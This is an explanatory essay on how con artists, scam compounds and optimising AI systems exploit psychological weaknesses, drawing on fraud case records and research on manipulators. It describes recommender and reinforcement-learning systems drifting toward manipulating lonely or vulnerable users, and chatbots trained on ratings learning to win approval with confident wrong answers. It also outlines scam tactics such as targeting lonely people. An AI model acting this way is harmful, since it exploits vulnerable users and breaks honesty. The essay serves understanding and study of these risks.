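# How human manipulators and optimising AI systems exploit psychological weaknesses

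## What it means to exploit a psychological weakness

To exploit a psychological weakness is to gain something at a person's expense by using a predictable feature of how they think, feel or learn. Con artists and scammers make a living this way. AI researchers now ask whether a program trained to hold attention or win approval could come to do the same, and whether it would do it better than people do.

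Human examples are easy to find. In *‘Please add me as a friend’*, the British consumer organisation Which? found 15 fraudsters in one month commenting on the Facebook page of The Good Grief Trust, a bereavement charity. Its investigators talked to one scammer who kept replying to posts about grief. The scammer asked whom they had recently lost, requested a picture, and eventually talked about starting a life together. Scammers needed no great insight to find a lonely target, because people who write about a death on such a page have already made their loss public.

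Suppose a social network uses a program to decide the order in which it shows posts. The program logs what each user reads and for how long. One user, recently widowed and often awake at two in the morning, keeps reading a certain kind of sad story, so the program moves more of them to the top. The user sleeps less and feels worse, and the network sells more advertisements. The program uses only numbers that predict which posts will keep this user reading. It has no entry marked "lonely", and nobody at the company has thought about widowed people.

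Both the scammer and the network profit from loneliness. Whether both exploit it depends on what the words mean.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and exploitation

Persuasion, in the wide sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. Some writers use the word only for fair argument. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) review research on language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. They prefer the wide sense because people or programs instructed to change someone's mind are likely to mix sound arguments with unsound tactics, and experimenters need a word for the mixture.

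Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or corrupting a person's judgement rather than by giving them good reasons. Recent AI research uses similar wording. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) refers to exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements. Philosophers still disagree about the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their accounts into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds awkward cases for each. Most people would call a teenager's persistent nagging for a new phone manipulative, even though it hides nothing and need not create a false belief, so the trickery account seems too narrow. The pressure account has the same problem with pure misdirection, which involves no pressure. Shlomo Cohen, in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), suspects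 that no definition will ever capture manipulation. The working definition above is broad enough to include guilt trips as well as lies, but it leaves some cases in doubt. A photograph of a smoker's lung, for example, moves people by emotion and adds no new facts, but it hardly corrupts their judgement if the danger is real.

Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what someone does. Coercion leaves judgement intact. A robbery victim can still reason well, but the robber has removed the other options. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests classifying influence by whether people are aware of it. Influence they know about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they do not, while influence they do not know about is manipulation. The nagging teenager is a counterexample to this rule too, since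 the parent knows about the nagging and objects to it but is not exactly coerced. Still, covertness deserves more weight with software than in the teenager's case, because few users know how a feed selects what they see.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. It contrasts this with a chess player exploiting a hole in an opponent's defence, which nobody considers wrong. Unfair advantage does not have to leave the victim worse off overall. John Locke gave the example of a merchant who sells an anchor, normally worth 100 pounds, to the captain of a ship in distress for 5,000. The captain is better off with the anchor, but has paid an extra 4,900 pounds out of desperation. Similarly, a lonely widowed person may take real comfort from a scammer's messages or from a feed, so "at the person's expense" has to mean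 that the person ends up worse off than fair dealing would have left them.

Someone can exploit a person without manipulating them, as Locke's merchant does, or manipulate without exploiting, as when a friend plays on guilt to stop someone going back to a violent partner. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) went further, treating exploitation as a branch of influence separate from persuasion and considering it largely hypothetical for AI. Its own example undercuts that separation, because a program that exploits users' poor command of a language in order to manipulate them does both at once, as the romance scammer does.

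### True statements and missing intentions

Carroll and colleagues show that manipulation does not need lies, using the example of someone who tries to keep a friend from flying by telling them about real, recent plane crashes. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion when a speaker selects facts to support a case. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which interpret the European Union's main law on AI, cite a ruling that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a person's decision.

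Yet an advocate in court also picks the helpful facts, and few people call that manipulation, because the jury expects it and hears the other side. A workable test is whether the appeal would still sway its target if they saw what it leaves out and knew why the speaker chose it. The crash stories fail this test because they would lose most of their force if the target also knew how many flights landed safely. An experimenter who counts only false statements will therefore miss a good deal of manipulation, whether by a person or a program.

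The ranking program raises a different difficulty because it harms a user without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm, which tries out content, layouts and notifications and keeps whatever raises purchases or time on the platform. It could easily settle on tricks that everyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some definitions exclude this case. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts influence as manipulation only if it deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires less even of human beings, who need only aim to get their way and be reckless about the means.

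A definition of manipulation that drops intention altogether would include a program that tries out actions at random, manipulates somebody once by accident, and never does it again. Carroll and colleagues point out that this seems too lax. The European Commission takes a middle position. It reads the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems as covering techniques that no human intended, including ones that a program picked up from its training data or because they won good ratings. The ban doesn't cover merely incidental behaviour, provided the company took suitable precautions. It also requires significant harm, so a few bad nights would probably not be enough.

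The ranking program keeps sad stories at the top because they keep the user reading, which raises its score and benefits the company. That is enough to call it exploitation, whether or not anyone intended it. If a software fault had put the same stories there without affecting the score, the user would have suffered just as much, but the harm would have been an accident rather than exploitation.

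### Weaknesses of everyone, of one person and of a moment

Nearly everyone has some of the same psychological weaknesses. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, though the risk is the same. People tend to keep the default setting on a form, and they may continue a long video series because of the hours they have already spent on it. An exploiter can use these weaknesses without knowing anything about the individual, so the same page design can be used on a million people.

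Other weaknesses are specific to one person. Iago ruins Othello partly by using a dropped handkerchief that many husbands would have ignored. To exploit a weakness like that, the exploiter has to learn about the individual, through long acquaintance or through data, and then tailor the message to that knowledge.

Some weaknesses come and go with circumstances, such as a bereavement or a debt. To exploit these, a manipulator mostly needs good timing. The scammers on the grief charity's page got it by choosing where to look. *Loneliest Seniors Vulnerable to Fraud*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports a 2013 study of people over 50 in which fraud was three times as common among the extremely depressed or lonely. The figure doesn't show which came first, since losing one's savings to a fraudster could well cause depression. Exploiters can also create the vulnerability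 themselves. Gaslighting, for example, makes people doubt their own judgement, which may leave them more open to the next attempt.

European law protects these groups unevenly. Alongside its general ban on manipulative systems, the AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness may count as such a situation, but it excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it. A lonely adult who is not old, disabled or poor must therefore rely on the general ban, which applies only if the system also appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision.

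### How a program raises a score by trial and error

An optimising system is a program whose behaviour a person or automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts to raise a measured score. The adjustments depend on feedback signals, which are measurable signs of whether an attempt worked, such as clicks, ratings, payments or replies. Scammers also rely on feedback signals, and may take a reply within a minute as a sign that the target is worth another message.

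A/B testing is the simplest procedure of this kind. A company shows version A of a message to one randomly chosen group of users and version B to another, then keeps the version that gets more responses. For example, a companion app might send 10,000 users the notification "You have a new message" and another 10,000 "Someone is thinking of you". If 800 people in the first group open the app and 900 in the second do, the rate is one percentage point higher with the second wording (9% rather than 8%), and the company adopts that wording for everybody.

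Now suppose that 1,000 people in each group are lonely. Among the other 9,000, 700 people opened the app with either wording. Among the lonely, the number rose from 100 to 200. The whole gain came from lonely people, but a company that looked only at the totals would have no reason to notice. After fifty such tests, the app will have drifted towards whatever works on the people who are easiest to influence.

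People usually write the variants in A/B testing, whereas a reinforcement learning program generates its own. The program takes an action and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar circumstances. The program must sometimes try something other than the best option it has found so far, or it would never discover a better one.

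For a feed, the action is the choice of posts, and the reward might be the minutes a user spends reading. The algorithm's choices depend heavily on how far ahead it adds up the rewards. A program that maximises only today's reward will pick whatever holds the user's attention as that user is now. A program that maximises the total over many days can do better by showing posts that reduce reading today but turn the user into someone who reads more next week. Carroll and colleagues describe this as an incentive to influence the user's future state, and remark that no recommender could addict anybody in a single step. They also find it ironic that platforms took an interest in long-run measures partly to get rid of clickbait, since those measures allow slower manipulation that is harder to detect.

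A program with an incentive to manipulate people may still never find the manipulative strategy, or may get stuck on a mediocre one, if it has too little data or training.

Developers train chatbots with a variant called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with a high predicted rating. The rating is an imperfect measure of quality, because people may approve of a wrong answer that sounds confident. Language models can also learn manipulation without any feedback, by imitating the many examples in the novels and web pages they learn from.

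### Understanding and working skill

None of these procedures has to produce an explanation. The company in the notification example knows that the second wording works but may not know why. Explicit understanding is the ability to say why something works, while working skill is the ability to do what works. People can have either without the other. A small child may be very good at getting what they want from a parent but unable to describe how, and a psychologist who has published on persuasion may be bad at selling cars.

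A language model might likewise become persuasive through understanding or through skill. Jones and Bergen list theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people believe and feel, as one possible source of persuasiveness, and this is close to understanding. They also observe that reinforcement learning has produced programs that play Go better than the researchers who trained them, and suggest that it might similarly produce arguments that persuade people in ways the operators cannot understand. That would be a skill, possibly without any understanding of the people being persuaded.

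Understanding why a message works should help an exploiter adapt when circumstances change. If they know it works because the reader is lonely, they can write a new one for a different country or medium. An exploiter who knows only that one wording outperformed another has to start testing again, which is a serious handicap for a scammer with a few dozen targets but a much smaller one for a platform with millions of users.

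### The argument in four claims

The case for expecting optimising systems to make exploitation worse rests on four claims.

1. People have regular features that others can exploit.
2. The best human exploiters succeed because they understand those features.
3. An optimising system can acquire the same understanding, or a working skill that does the same job.
4. Such a system can therefore exploit people more effectively than human manipulators do, or exploit more of them.

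Evidence on the first claim comes from case records of manipulators and from laboratory tasks that measure how predictably people can steer one another's choices. This claim is the least controversial of the four, though a real regularity in people's behaviour can still be too small to be worth exploiting.

The second claim is hard to establish. Most records are of swindlers who succeeded, which may make swindlers seem better at reading people than they are, and one who approaches a thousand people will look perceptive to the three who pay. A better test would compare how well skilled manipulators and people who tried and failed judge what others think and feel. If success turned out to depend mainly on persistence or a lack of scruple, there would still be reason to worry about machines, because a program does not tire and, as Jones and Bergen note, language models do not face the social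 and emotional consequences that hold most human deceivers back.

The relevant evidence for the third claim comes from experiments in which researchers reward a program for steering choices or winning approval, then check whether it discovers manipulation that nobody taught it. Results with simulated users are weaker evidence than results with real ones, because a simulated person has only the weaknesses that its designers or training data supplied.

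The fourth claim does not follow from the third, because a program might learn to manipulate and still do it no better than a practised human. Testing "more effectively" requires comparing AI with skilled people under the same conditions. The results depend on whether those people are manipulators or expert persuaders, such as champion debaters, whose proven skill is in legitimate persuasion. It also matters whether the experimenters measure opinions or compliance (whether people do what the influencer asks), since a scammer gains only if the victim hands over the money. "More of them" is a question about cost and reach, which observations of products in use and economic argument can address even if the effect on each person is modest. Jones and Bergen give reasons to doubt both parts of the claim. Advertisers and campaigners have refined their methods for a long time and may have left little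 room for improvement, and messages from opposing sides may cancel out. The second reason is weaker for fraud, where nobody is sending the victim opposing messages.

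## Case records of how human manipulators work

The best-known account of how professional con artists operate is *The Big Con*, by the linguist David Maurer (1940). Maurer set out to record the slang of American swindlers, but he had to explain their swindles to define their terms. He talked to con men, who told him things he could not find in libraries or police records. Swindlers distinguished between the short con, which takes whatever money the victim is carrying, and the big con, which sends the victim home to fetch more. The big con flourished between about 1900 and the Depression, but its stages are still recognisable in online scams.

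### The stages of a confidence game

Con men called their target the mark. The roper, a respectable-looking traveller, found marks by striking up conversations on trains and ocean liners. Ropers looked for people with money. Luc Sante, introducing a later edition of Maurer's book, describes dentists and wholesale grocers who had made fortunes in a rising stock market and credited their own good judgement. Such people may have suited ropers especially well, because they would not have been surprised to come across another clever deal.

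After winning the mark's trust, the roper introduced him to an accomplice called the inside man, who ran the rest of the con. According to the book notes on biblio-excerptise, Maurer thought inside men needed "a superb knowledge of psychology" to control a mark for days or weeks.

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1952), in *On Cooling the Mark Out*, describes what came next. The con men offered the mark a share in a gambling venture he believed was rigged in his favour. They might stage it in a fake betting shop, with dozens of other con men playing the staff and customers. The mark won some money, and the team persuaded him to put in more. Then an "accident" or "mistake" wiped out his whole stake, and the con men left.

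The early win matters because a careful investor would also try a small stake first, so a mark who receives real money seems to have tested the scheme and found it sound. If the con men pay out $500 and later take $50,000, the payout costs them only 1% of what they take. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, found the same step in romance scams run from South-East Asia, where victims see small gains on a fake investment site and can often withdraw some of the money.

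After the mark's win, the con artist asks for much more money. Maurer describes marks who emptied their bank accounts, sold property, borrowed from friends and embezzled from their employers. The Marginalian (2016), summarising Maria Konnikova's book on cons, observes that victims at this stage mostly persuade themselves. Money already spent adds to the pressure. One victim interviewed for the Office of Fair Trading's *The psychology of scams* (2009) reasoned that an earlier payment was gone whatever happened, so he might as well send another £12. Romance scammers exploit the same reasoning by inventing a fee whenever the victim tries to withdraw the balance.

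### Keeping the victim quiet

A victim who complained to the police hurt the con men's business, because the complaint warned off future marks and upset any officers the con men had not yet bribed. So one member of the team sometimes stayed behind to console the victim, which con men called "cooling the mark out".

Goffman argues that a mark is angry about more than the lost money. By joining what seemed a sure thing, the mark had committed himself to the idea that he was shrewd, and the loss proved that he was an easy victim. The consoler's job was to give him a version of events he could live with. Goffman finds similar consolations throughout social life, such as letting people rage until they calm down, or leaving them a slight hope that the loss has not really happened. The victim also has a reason to stay silent, since nobody else need then find out.

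Fear, like consolation, can keep victims from reporting a crime. Stajano and Wilson (2009), in *Understanding scam victims*, describe a currency con, staged for television, in which an accomplice pretended to have lost money alongside the victims, then warned them that a criminal gang might retaliate if they went to the police. Thieves can also keep each loss too small to be worth reporting, for example by taking a few dollars from each of several thousand credit cards.

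Honest people can be conned. Stajano and Wilson describe a scam in which people stop to help a woman change a tyre and she drives off in their car. Maurer, however, thought that the victim's own dishonesty was essential, and con men liked to say that you can't cheat an honest man. A mark who had tried to profit from a rigged race could hardly complain without admitting it. Con men also had a motive for believing the saying. Goffman notes that they protected themselves from remorse by regarding the mark as a fool who wanted illegal gains but couldn't get them.

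Goffman adds little independent evidence about how cons work. He took his criminal terminology mainly from Maurer, and he was more interested in how people adjust to failure of any kind, such as losing a job or a fiancé. His explanation of the victims' silence is plausible, but he gives no figures for how many stayed silent or for their reasons.

### Why the methods work on sensible people

Frank Stajano, a computer security researcher, and Paul Wilson, a conjuror, drew their evidence from *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series in which Wilson and two colleagues carried out hundreds of scams on unsuspecting people, filmed them with hidden cameras and gave the money back. From these scams, Stajano and Wilson derived seven principles: distraction, obedience to authority, following the herd, dishonesty, deception, need and greed, and time pressure. When Stajano and Wilson (2011) revised *Understanding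 scam victims*, they added kindness to the list and dropped deception, which was probably an improvement, since every scam involves deception.

The Exeter team interviewed 25 victims at length, analysed the wording of 583 scam letters, emails and web pages, surveyed the public and posted out a simulated prize draw. The psychologist Robert Cialdini had earlier worked undercover among salespeople and fundraisers to see how they got people to say yes. His principles of persuasion are reciprocation, commitment and consistency, social proof (doing what others do), liking, authority and scarcity.

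Authority, social proof and some form of urgency appear in all three sets of findings. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the Exeter team took several of their candidates from Cialdini. Still, Cialdini studied mostly legal trades, and Stajano and Wilson found that all his principles applied to the scams they examined, so fraudsters seem to use ordinary sales techniques.

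These techniques exploit habits that usually serve people well. As the Exeter team point out, nobody could compare every possible purchase before buying anything, so people rely on simple rules that give a good enough result. Some evidence suggests that simple rules can even work better than more laborious reasoning. Such a rule depends on a cue, such as a uniform, that normally goes with something real, and a con artist supplies the cue without the real thing.

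It usually makes sense to obey someone who looks like a police officer, because most such people are genuine and policing would be impossible if everyone demanded proof. In one staged scam, Wilson posed as a policeman and told a car buyer to stay in his seat or face arrest. The man sat there for more than 20 minutes after Wilson had driven away.

Copying other people is sensible when they have chosen independently. A restaurant full of diners who each chose it for themselves is more likely to be good than an empty one. In three-card monte, a street betting game, most of the cheerful winners work for the dealer, so ten of them are no better evidence than one. Acting quickly is also reasonable when something is scarce, because someone else may take it. A scammer can create the same urgency with a false deadline. One of the Exeter interviewees said, "If I'd taken time, I would've thought myself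 out of it".

People who stick to their decisions don't have to make them again, and others find them easier to deal with. Scammers exploit this by asking for something trivial first, such as a phone call, and for money only later. Returning favours lets people help each other without haggling over every exchange, but it also means that a small gift, or a claim to be bending the rules for someone, can create a sense of debt. Friends generally treat people better than strangers do, so scammers try to seem like friends by paying compliments and claiming to have had similar troubles. They also exploit kindness, which is usually well placed because most strangers who ask for help with a tyre do need it.

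Strong desires make people concentrate on getting what they want, which is normally an advantage. A young woman at one of Wilson's fake recruitment agencies was so intent on filling in her form accurately that she never wondered whether the agency was real. The Exeter team found that appeals to authority and to strong desires or fears were the most consistent features of the scams they studied.

The team also found that victims often knew more than average about the subject of the scam, such as investments or lotteries, and reported thinking harder about the offer than non-victims did. These findings don't fit the popular picture of a careless victim. The extra thinking may mean little, because many non-victims threw the letter away without reading it. The team attribute the effect of knowledge to overconfidence. That may be right, but people who follow the stock market are also more likely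 to read an investment offer.

The habits may be nearly universal, but some people give way to them more than others. The Exeter team estimated that 10% to 20% of the population are particularly vulnerable to scams, depending on the measure. Victims also reported less control over their emotions than non-victims, though people who have just lost money may underrate their self-control. If vulnerability is this uneven, a scammer could gain a lot by finding vulnerable people and dropping the rest.

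### Inside the scam compounds

In the romance scams that Gressel and colleagues studied, a stranger texts the victim, builds a friendship or romance over weeks or months, and then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run these scams from guarded compounds, many of them in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them forced into the work by traffickers, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

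The low-level workers send out large numbers of opening messages. In the first few conversations they must find out the target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team then decides whether to continue. The team drops people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts, because the weeks of chat that follow take so much labour. It favours people who are lonely or eager for company.

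Workers then follow a playbook to build the target's trust. A trafficking survivor from Malaysia recalled copying and pasting scripted dialogue, although the training also covered emotional support and a personality test. Insiders consistently said that once the target trusts the worker, a senior operator takes over and extracts the money.

In one division of about 300 people at a compound in Myanmar, 87% of the staff (about 260) worked on first contact and trust-building. The researchers worked out this figure from insiders' accounts, including floor plans that trafficking victims sketched, and from staffing data that personnel officers confirmed. The people who carried out the final extraction must have been a small group, because the other 13% also included managers, money launderers and technical staff. Other compounds may divide the work differently.

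Most of these workers are unlike Maurer's inside man. Many arrived with no experience and against their will, and the syndicates designed the training to make success depend less on social skills. The scripts still reflect a good deal of understanding of their targets. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, a job that made her look financially independent and that most men would not ask about in detail. Whoever chose that persona could explain exactly why it worked, but a worker could use it without being able to invent it.

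Managers refine the scripts, but it is unclear from the interviews how much they reason about victims' psychology and how much they simply keep whatever gets replies. Keeping whatever gets replies is a rough version of the A/B testing that companies use on notifications. The Exeter team noticed that postal scammers similarly copied earlier scams or legitimate advertising. However a script is improved, the organisation keeps the improvement when a worker leaves and can give it to hundreds of others.

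Organisations that have worked on many victims therefore seem to carry out much of the successful exploitation, and gifted individuals carry out less of it than people commonly think. This was partly true of Maurer's con men too. He compared their big swindles to carefully rehearsed plays. He said they rarely went to prison because they were highly intelligent, but also because they were organised, corrupt officials helped them and victims were reluctant to incriminate themselves.

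The main evidence on the other side comes from the final extraction, which, according to Gressel and colleagues, requires improvisation, careful reading of emotional cues and quick responses to resistance, so syndicates give it only to their most skilled people. Wilson showed this kind of skill on television when he posed as a parking valet in Las Vegas. One driver refused to hand over his car because a thief had robbed him that way before. Wilson praised the car, suggested that the man park it by the entrance where he could watch it, and then asked for the keys, which the man gave him. A script could include this reply, but someone would have to think of it first.

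Syndicates may have other reasons for giving the last stage to senior operators. That stage involves large sums of money and access to the laundering system, and few bosses would trust a captive worker with either. The handover suggests that skill matters most near the end of a scam, but it doesn't show how much of the senior operators' success comes from understanding people.

### How the compounds used AI in 2024 and 2025

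From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI. All 34 said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, and 30 insiders mentioned being told to use ChatGPT through software that hides the user's location.

Workers mainly used it to polish drafts, translate, and write replies from the pasted-in conversation. Translation let them approach people in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese as fluently as a native speaker. Drafting replies from the chat history goes further, because it tailors them to the individual and leaves the worker less to decide about what to say. The researchers classed these uses as routine, meaning at least 75% of interviewees described them.

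Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials, in which a model wrote many variations of the opening message or one worker used AI to keep up conversations with several victims at once. Managers also circulated collections of prompts that had worked well, so they were now refining scripts for the model as well as for their staff.

None of the insiders reported a compound that had fully automated trust-building. They said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model. The models' ability may have been less of an obstacle, because a chatbot won more trust than briefly trained human partners did in a seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues. The researchers expected falling prices and police raids to push syndicates towards full automation. Their interviews ended in 2025, and they had already seen automation increase over the previous year, so compounds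 probably do more with AI now than their account describes.

### Missing failures and embellished successes

Con men tell plausible stories for a living, and most would rather seem brilliant than lucky. Maurer could not check everything they told him, and he also changed some details himself to protect his sources and avoid trouble with respectable citizens. He attributed some episodes to people who had nothing to do with them and sometimes used the names of dead con men for living ones. He insisted that these changes were superficial, but nobody can now compare the book with his notes, because he asked in his will for his archive to be destroyed.

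Later researchers had little to add about the swindlers themselves. In 2009 the Exeter team found only about 30 articles in peer-reviewed journals that mentioned scams at all, and no systematic study of how scammers behave. The closest they found were confessional books by former scammers, which the team thought readers should treat with caution.

Accounts of failed manipulation are even harder to find than reliable accounts of success. One woman at Wilson's fake recruitment agency refused to give any information that a thief could use. She worked with the Metropolitan Police, helping victims of fraud. The producer cut her from the programme over Wilson's protests, so viewers saw only people who fell for the scam.

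Case records that leave out failed cons make it difficult to tell which parts of a con persuade victims. If 90% of the scam letters that made money carried an official-looking seal, that would support the authority principle only if the seal was less common on letters that made no money. A collection of scam letters is good evidence of what scammers believe will work, but that may differ from what does. Victims' explanations have a similar problem, because people who resisted the same appeal would seldom have a reason to contact a researcher.

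The compounds probably have much better evidence. Their chat records would include the people who stopped replying and those a team decided to drop, and a researcher with access could compare one script or worker with another. Gressel and colleagues had to rely on interviews, which they could not record because of the danger to the interviewees.

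## Tests of whether successful manipulators understand people better

Without the compounds' chat records, researchers have had to test indirectly whether successful manipulators understand people better. Psychologists give people questionnaires that measure how callous or manipulative they are, then check whether high scorers judge others more accurately. Political scientists ask professional campaigners to predict which messages will change people's minds.

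"Understanding people" covers several abilities, and someone may have one without the others. A scammer might be good at spotting lonely people but poor at reading their moods, or might read moods well but not know which opening message will get the most replies.

Most of the psychologists' questionnaires measure three "dark" traits. Psychopathy combines callousness with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Machiavellianism is a cynical readiness to manipulate people for gain, and narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance. Most participants are students or other members of the public, so a high scorer is usually just more callous than the other participants.

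### Spotting vulnerable people

Some research suggests that crime victims tend to walk differently from other people. Wheeler, Book and Costello (*Psychopathic Traits and Perceptions of Victim Vulnerability*, 2009) showed 47 male students at a Canadian university short clips of 12 people walking, some of whom had been victims. The students imagined being muggers and rated how vulnerable each walker looked on a 10-point scale. Those with more psychopathic traits were better at telling victims from non-victims. But they couldn't identify which features of the walk guided them, so they seem to have had a practical skill without explicitly understanding it.

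Book, Costello and Camilleri (2013), in *Psychopathy and Victim Selection*, ran a similar test on 47 inmates of a maximum-security prison in Ontario. Inmates who scored higher on Factor 1, the interpersonal and emotional side of psychopathy, were again more accurate, and they were also more likely to mention the person's walk when they explained their ratings. This skill may not come from experience of crime, since Dinkins (2015), in *Psychopathy and Perception of Vulnerability*, found no link between past criminal behaviour and accuracy in an online version of the test.

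Ritchie, Blais and Forth (2019) tested 126 undergraduates in *"Evil" intentions* and found that accuracy rose with psychopathy, Machiavellianism and everyday sadism, but not with narcissism. Once they accounted for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism did not improve the prediction.

Other results are less consistent. In *Identifying vulnerability to violence*, Ritchie, Blais and colleagues (2018) showed 291 undergraduates eight clips of women walking down a hallway. They found a link between psychopathy and accuracy among male observers but not among women. Dinkins found it when white or black men judged men of their own race, but not among women. The part of the psychopathy scale linked to accuracy also varied between studies. It was Factor 1 for the prisoners, but Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial side, for both groups of undergraduates. Researchers who try several subscales and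 subgroups have a good chance of finding a correlation somewhere, so the true effect may be smaller than the early studies suggested.

Callous people may also do well on such tests because they think everyone is vulnerable. Suppose that six of the twelve walkers are victims. An observer who calls all twelve vulnerable will identify every victim, but will also mislabel six non-victims. Denardo Roney, Falkenbach and Aveson (2021) found a similar pattern in *Psychopathy and Victim Selection*. Their clips included victims who had studied self-defence, whom participants found especially hard to recognise as victims. Participants with high Factor 2 scores recognised more of these victims, but also mistook more non-victims for victims.

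Studies of how people judge strangers' personalities also suggest that dark traits go more with a negative view of others than with accurate judgement. In *How evil people choose their victims* (Li Chung, Charles and colleagues, 2016), 60 people watched videos of conversations, and those with darker personalities tended to see every target as vulnerable. Black's *The Dark Triad and interpersonal assessment of vulnerability* found that such people saw others as more anxious, more depressed and lower in self-esteem. Few of its results on accuracy were significant, and in those the dark personalities did worse. In *Psychopathic Traits and Interpersonal Judgment*, a study of 131 undergraduates, psychopathic traits were associated with better judgement of certain emotions and personality traits, but more strongly with a generally negative view of other people.

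This bias can't explain everything, because Wheeler and colleagues measured accuracy on both victims and non-victims, and someone who calls everyone vulnerable gains on the victims only by losing on the non-victims. Some callous men probably have a modest ability to pick out people who have been attacked. It is less clear that this ability would help a con artist, because a romance scammer never sees the target walk, and Machiavellianism, the trait closest to a swindler's temperament, predicted nothing beyond what it shares with psychopathy.

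A scammer may do better by believing that everyone is vulnerable than by judging people correctly. Messaging the wrong person wastes only a few seconds, without the risk of a fight that a mugger faces. Scammers who overrate their chances will send more messages, and they will learn from the replies who was worth approaching.

### Reading thoughts and feelings

Cognitive empathy is the ability to recognise what other people think and feel, while affective empathy means sharing the feeling. A swindler would seem to need to recognise distress, and would find the work easier without sharing it.

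*Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* (Duradoni, Gursesli and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 studies and found little sign that manipulative people are unusually good at cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others think and feel. About 80% of the correlations between Machiavellianism and cognitive empathy were negative, as were about 90% of those for psychopathy. More than half of the correlations for narcissism were positive, but the reviewers doubted whether narcissists had answered the questions truthfully.

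*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies with 5,328 participants and found a correlation of −0.089 between Machiavellianism and cognitive empathy, the ability to recognise others' feelings. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. The result accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people. Machiavellianism had a stronger negative correlation with affective empathy, or sharing others' feelings (−0.291), as did psychopathy (−0.347). By their own account, Machiavellian people share others' feelings less than most people do but recognise them almost as well.

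Their own account may be wrong, since these studies mostly measured empathy by questionnaire. Shukla and Upadhyay cite evidence that self-reported empathy reflects people's motivation to empathise rather than their skill.

Tests of performance give mixed results. In the Eyes Test, participants look at 36 photographs of people's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Al Aïn, Carré and colleagues (2013), in *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?*, gave it to 107 French adults, and the more Machiavellian ones scored lower (a correlation of −0.25). The link came mainly from questions about a cynical view of human nature. For the questions about using deceit, the correlation was only −0.12, which could easily be chance. Cynics may misread people because they expect the worst of them, but a willingness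 to deceive seems to make little difference to how well someone reads others.

*Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, by Gillespie and Abu-Akel, gives more support to the popular idea that manipulators read people well. The study gave 92 adults a test that Dolan (2025) describes in *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind-reading ability. One result was particularly surprising*. Participants watch a film about four friends having dinner, with some flirting, sarcasm and misunderstanding, and answer questions about what the characters think and feel. People who scored higher for "meanness", the callous part of psychopathy, made fewer mistakes and were less likely to read too much into the characters' behaviour. The sample was small and mostly young women, but the task is closer to real social life than judging photographs is.

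Perhaps skill at mind-reading matters only in people who already want to manipulate others. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition* (Schmitt, Sindermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea in 198 German and 223 Chinese participants. Among German women, Machiavellianism and narcissism were most strongly linked to manipulation in those who did well on the Eyes Test. Psychopathy showed a similar pattern among German men. No such pattern appeared among Chinese men or women. Testing three traits in four groups gave twelve chances to find the pattern, and it appeared in three.

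A larger problem with this research is that the scales measure willingness to manipulate people and provide little evidence of success. The usual Machiavellianism questionnaire measures how far people agree with statements about deceit and human nature. On the manipulation scale that Schmitt and colleagues used, people rate claims such as "I can use my emotional skills to make others feel guilty", and they may overrate their ability. Jonason, Lyons and colleagues, in *What a tangled web we weave*, found that psychopathy and Machiavellianism were associated with telling more lies, but someone who lies often without fooling anyone could still get a very high score.

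In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, Wright, Berry and colleagues directly measured how well people lied and spotted lies. They seated 75 adults in groups of five and had them take turns speaking for 20 to 30 seconds on topics such as animal testing. A tablet told each speaker whether to give their real opinion or lie, and the other four judged whether the speaker was telling the truth. The best liars and the best judges could win £50. Dark traits made no difference to either skill.

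The good liars were, however, better than others at detecting lies (the correlation between the two skills was about 0.47). This is some of the best evidence that people who deceive well also read others well. The researchers attribute both skills to practice. Participants who considered lying more acceptable were also better at it, presumably because they had done it more, although they may also have had less guilt to hide. When judging whether statements were true, though, participants were right only 51.5% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50%.

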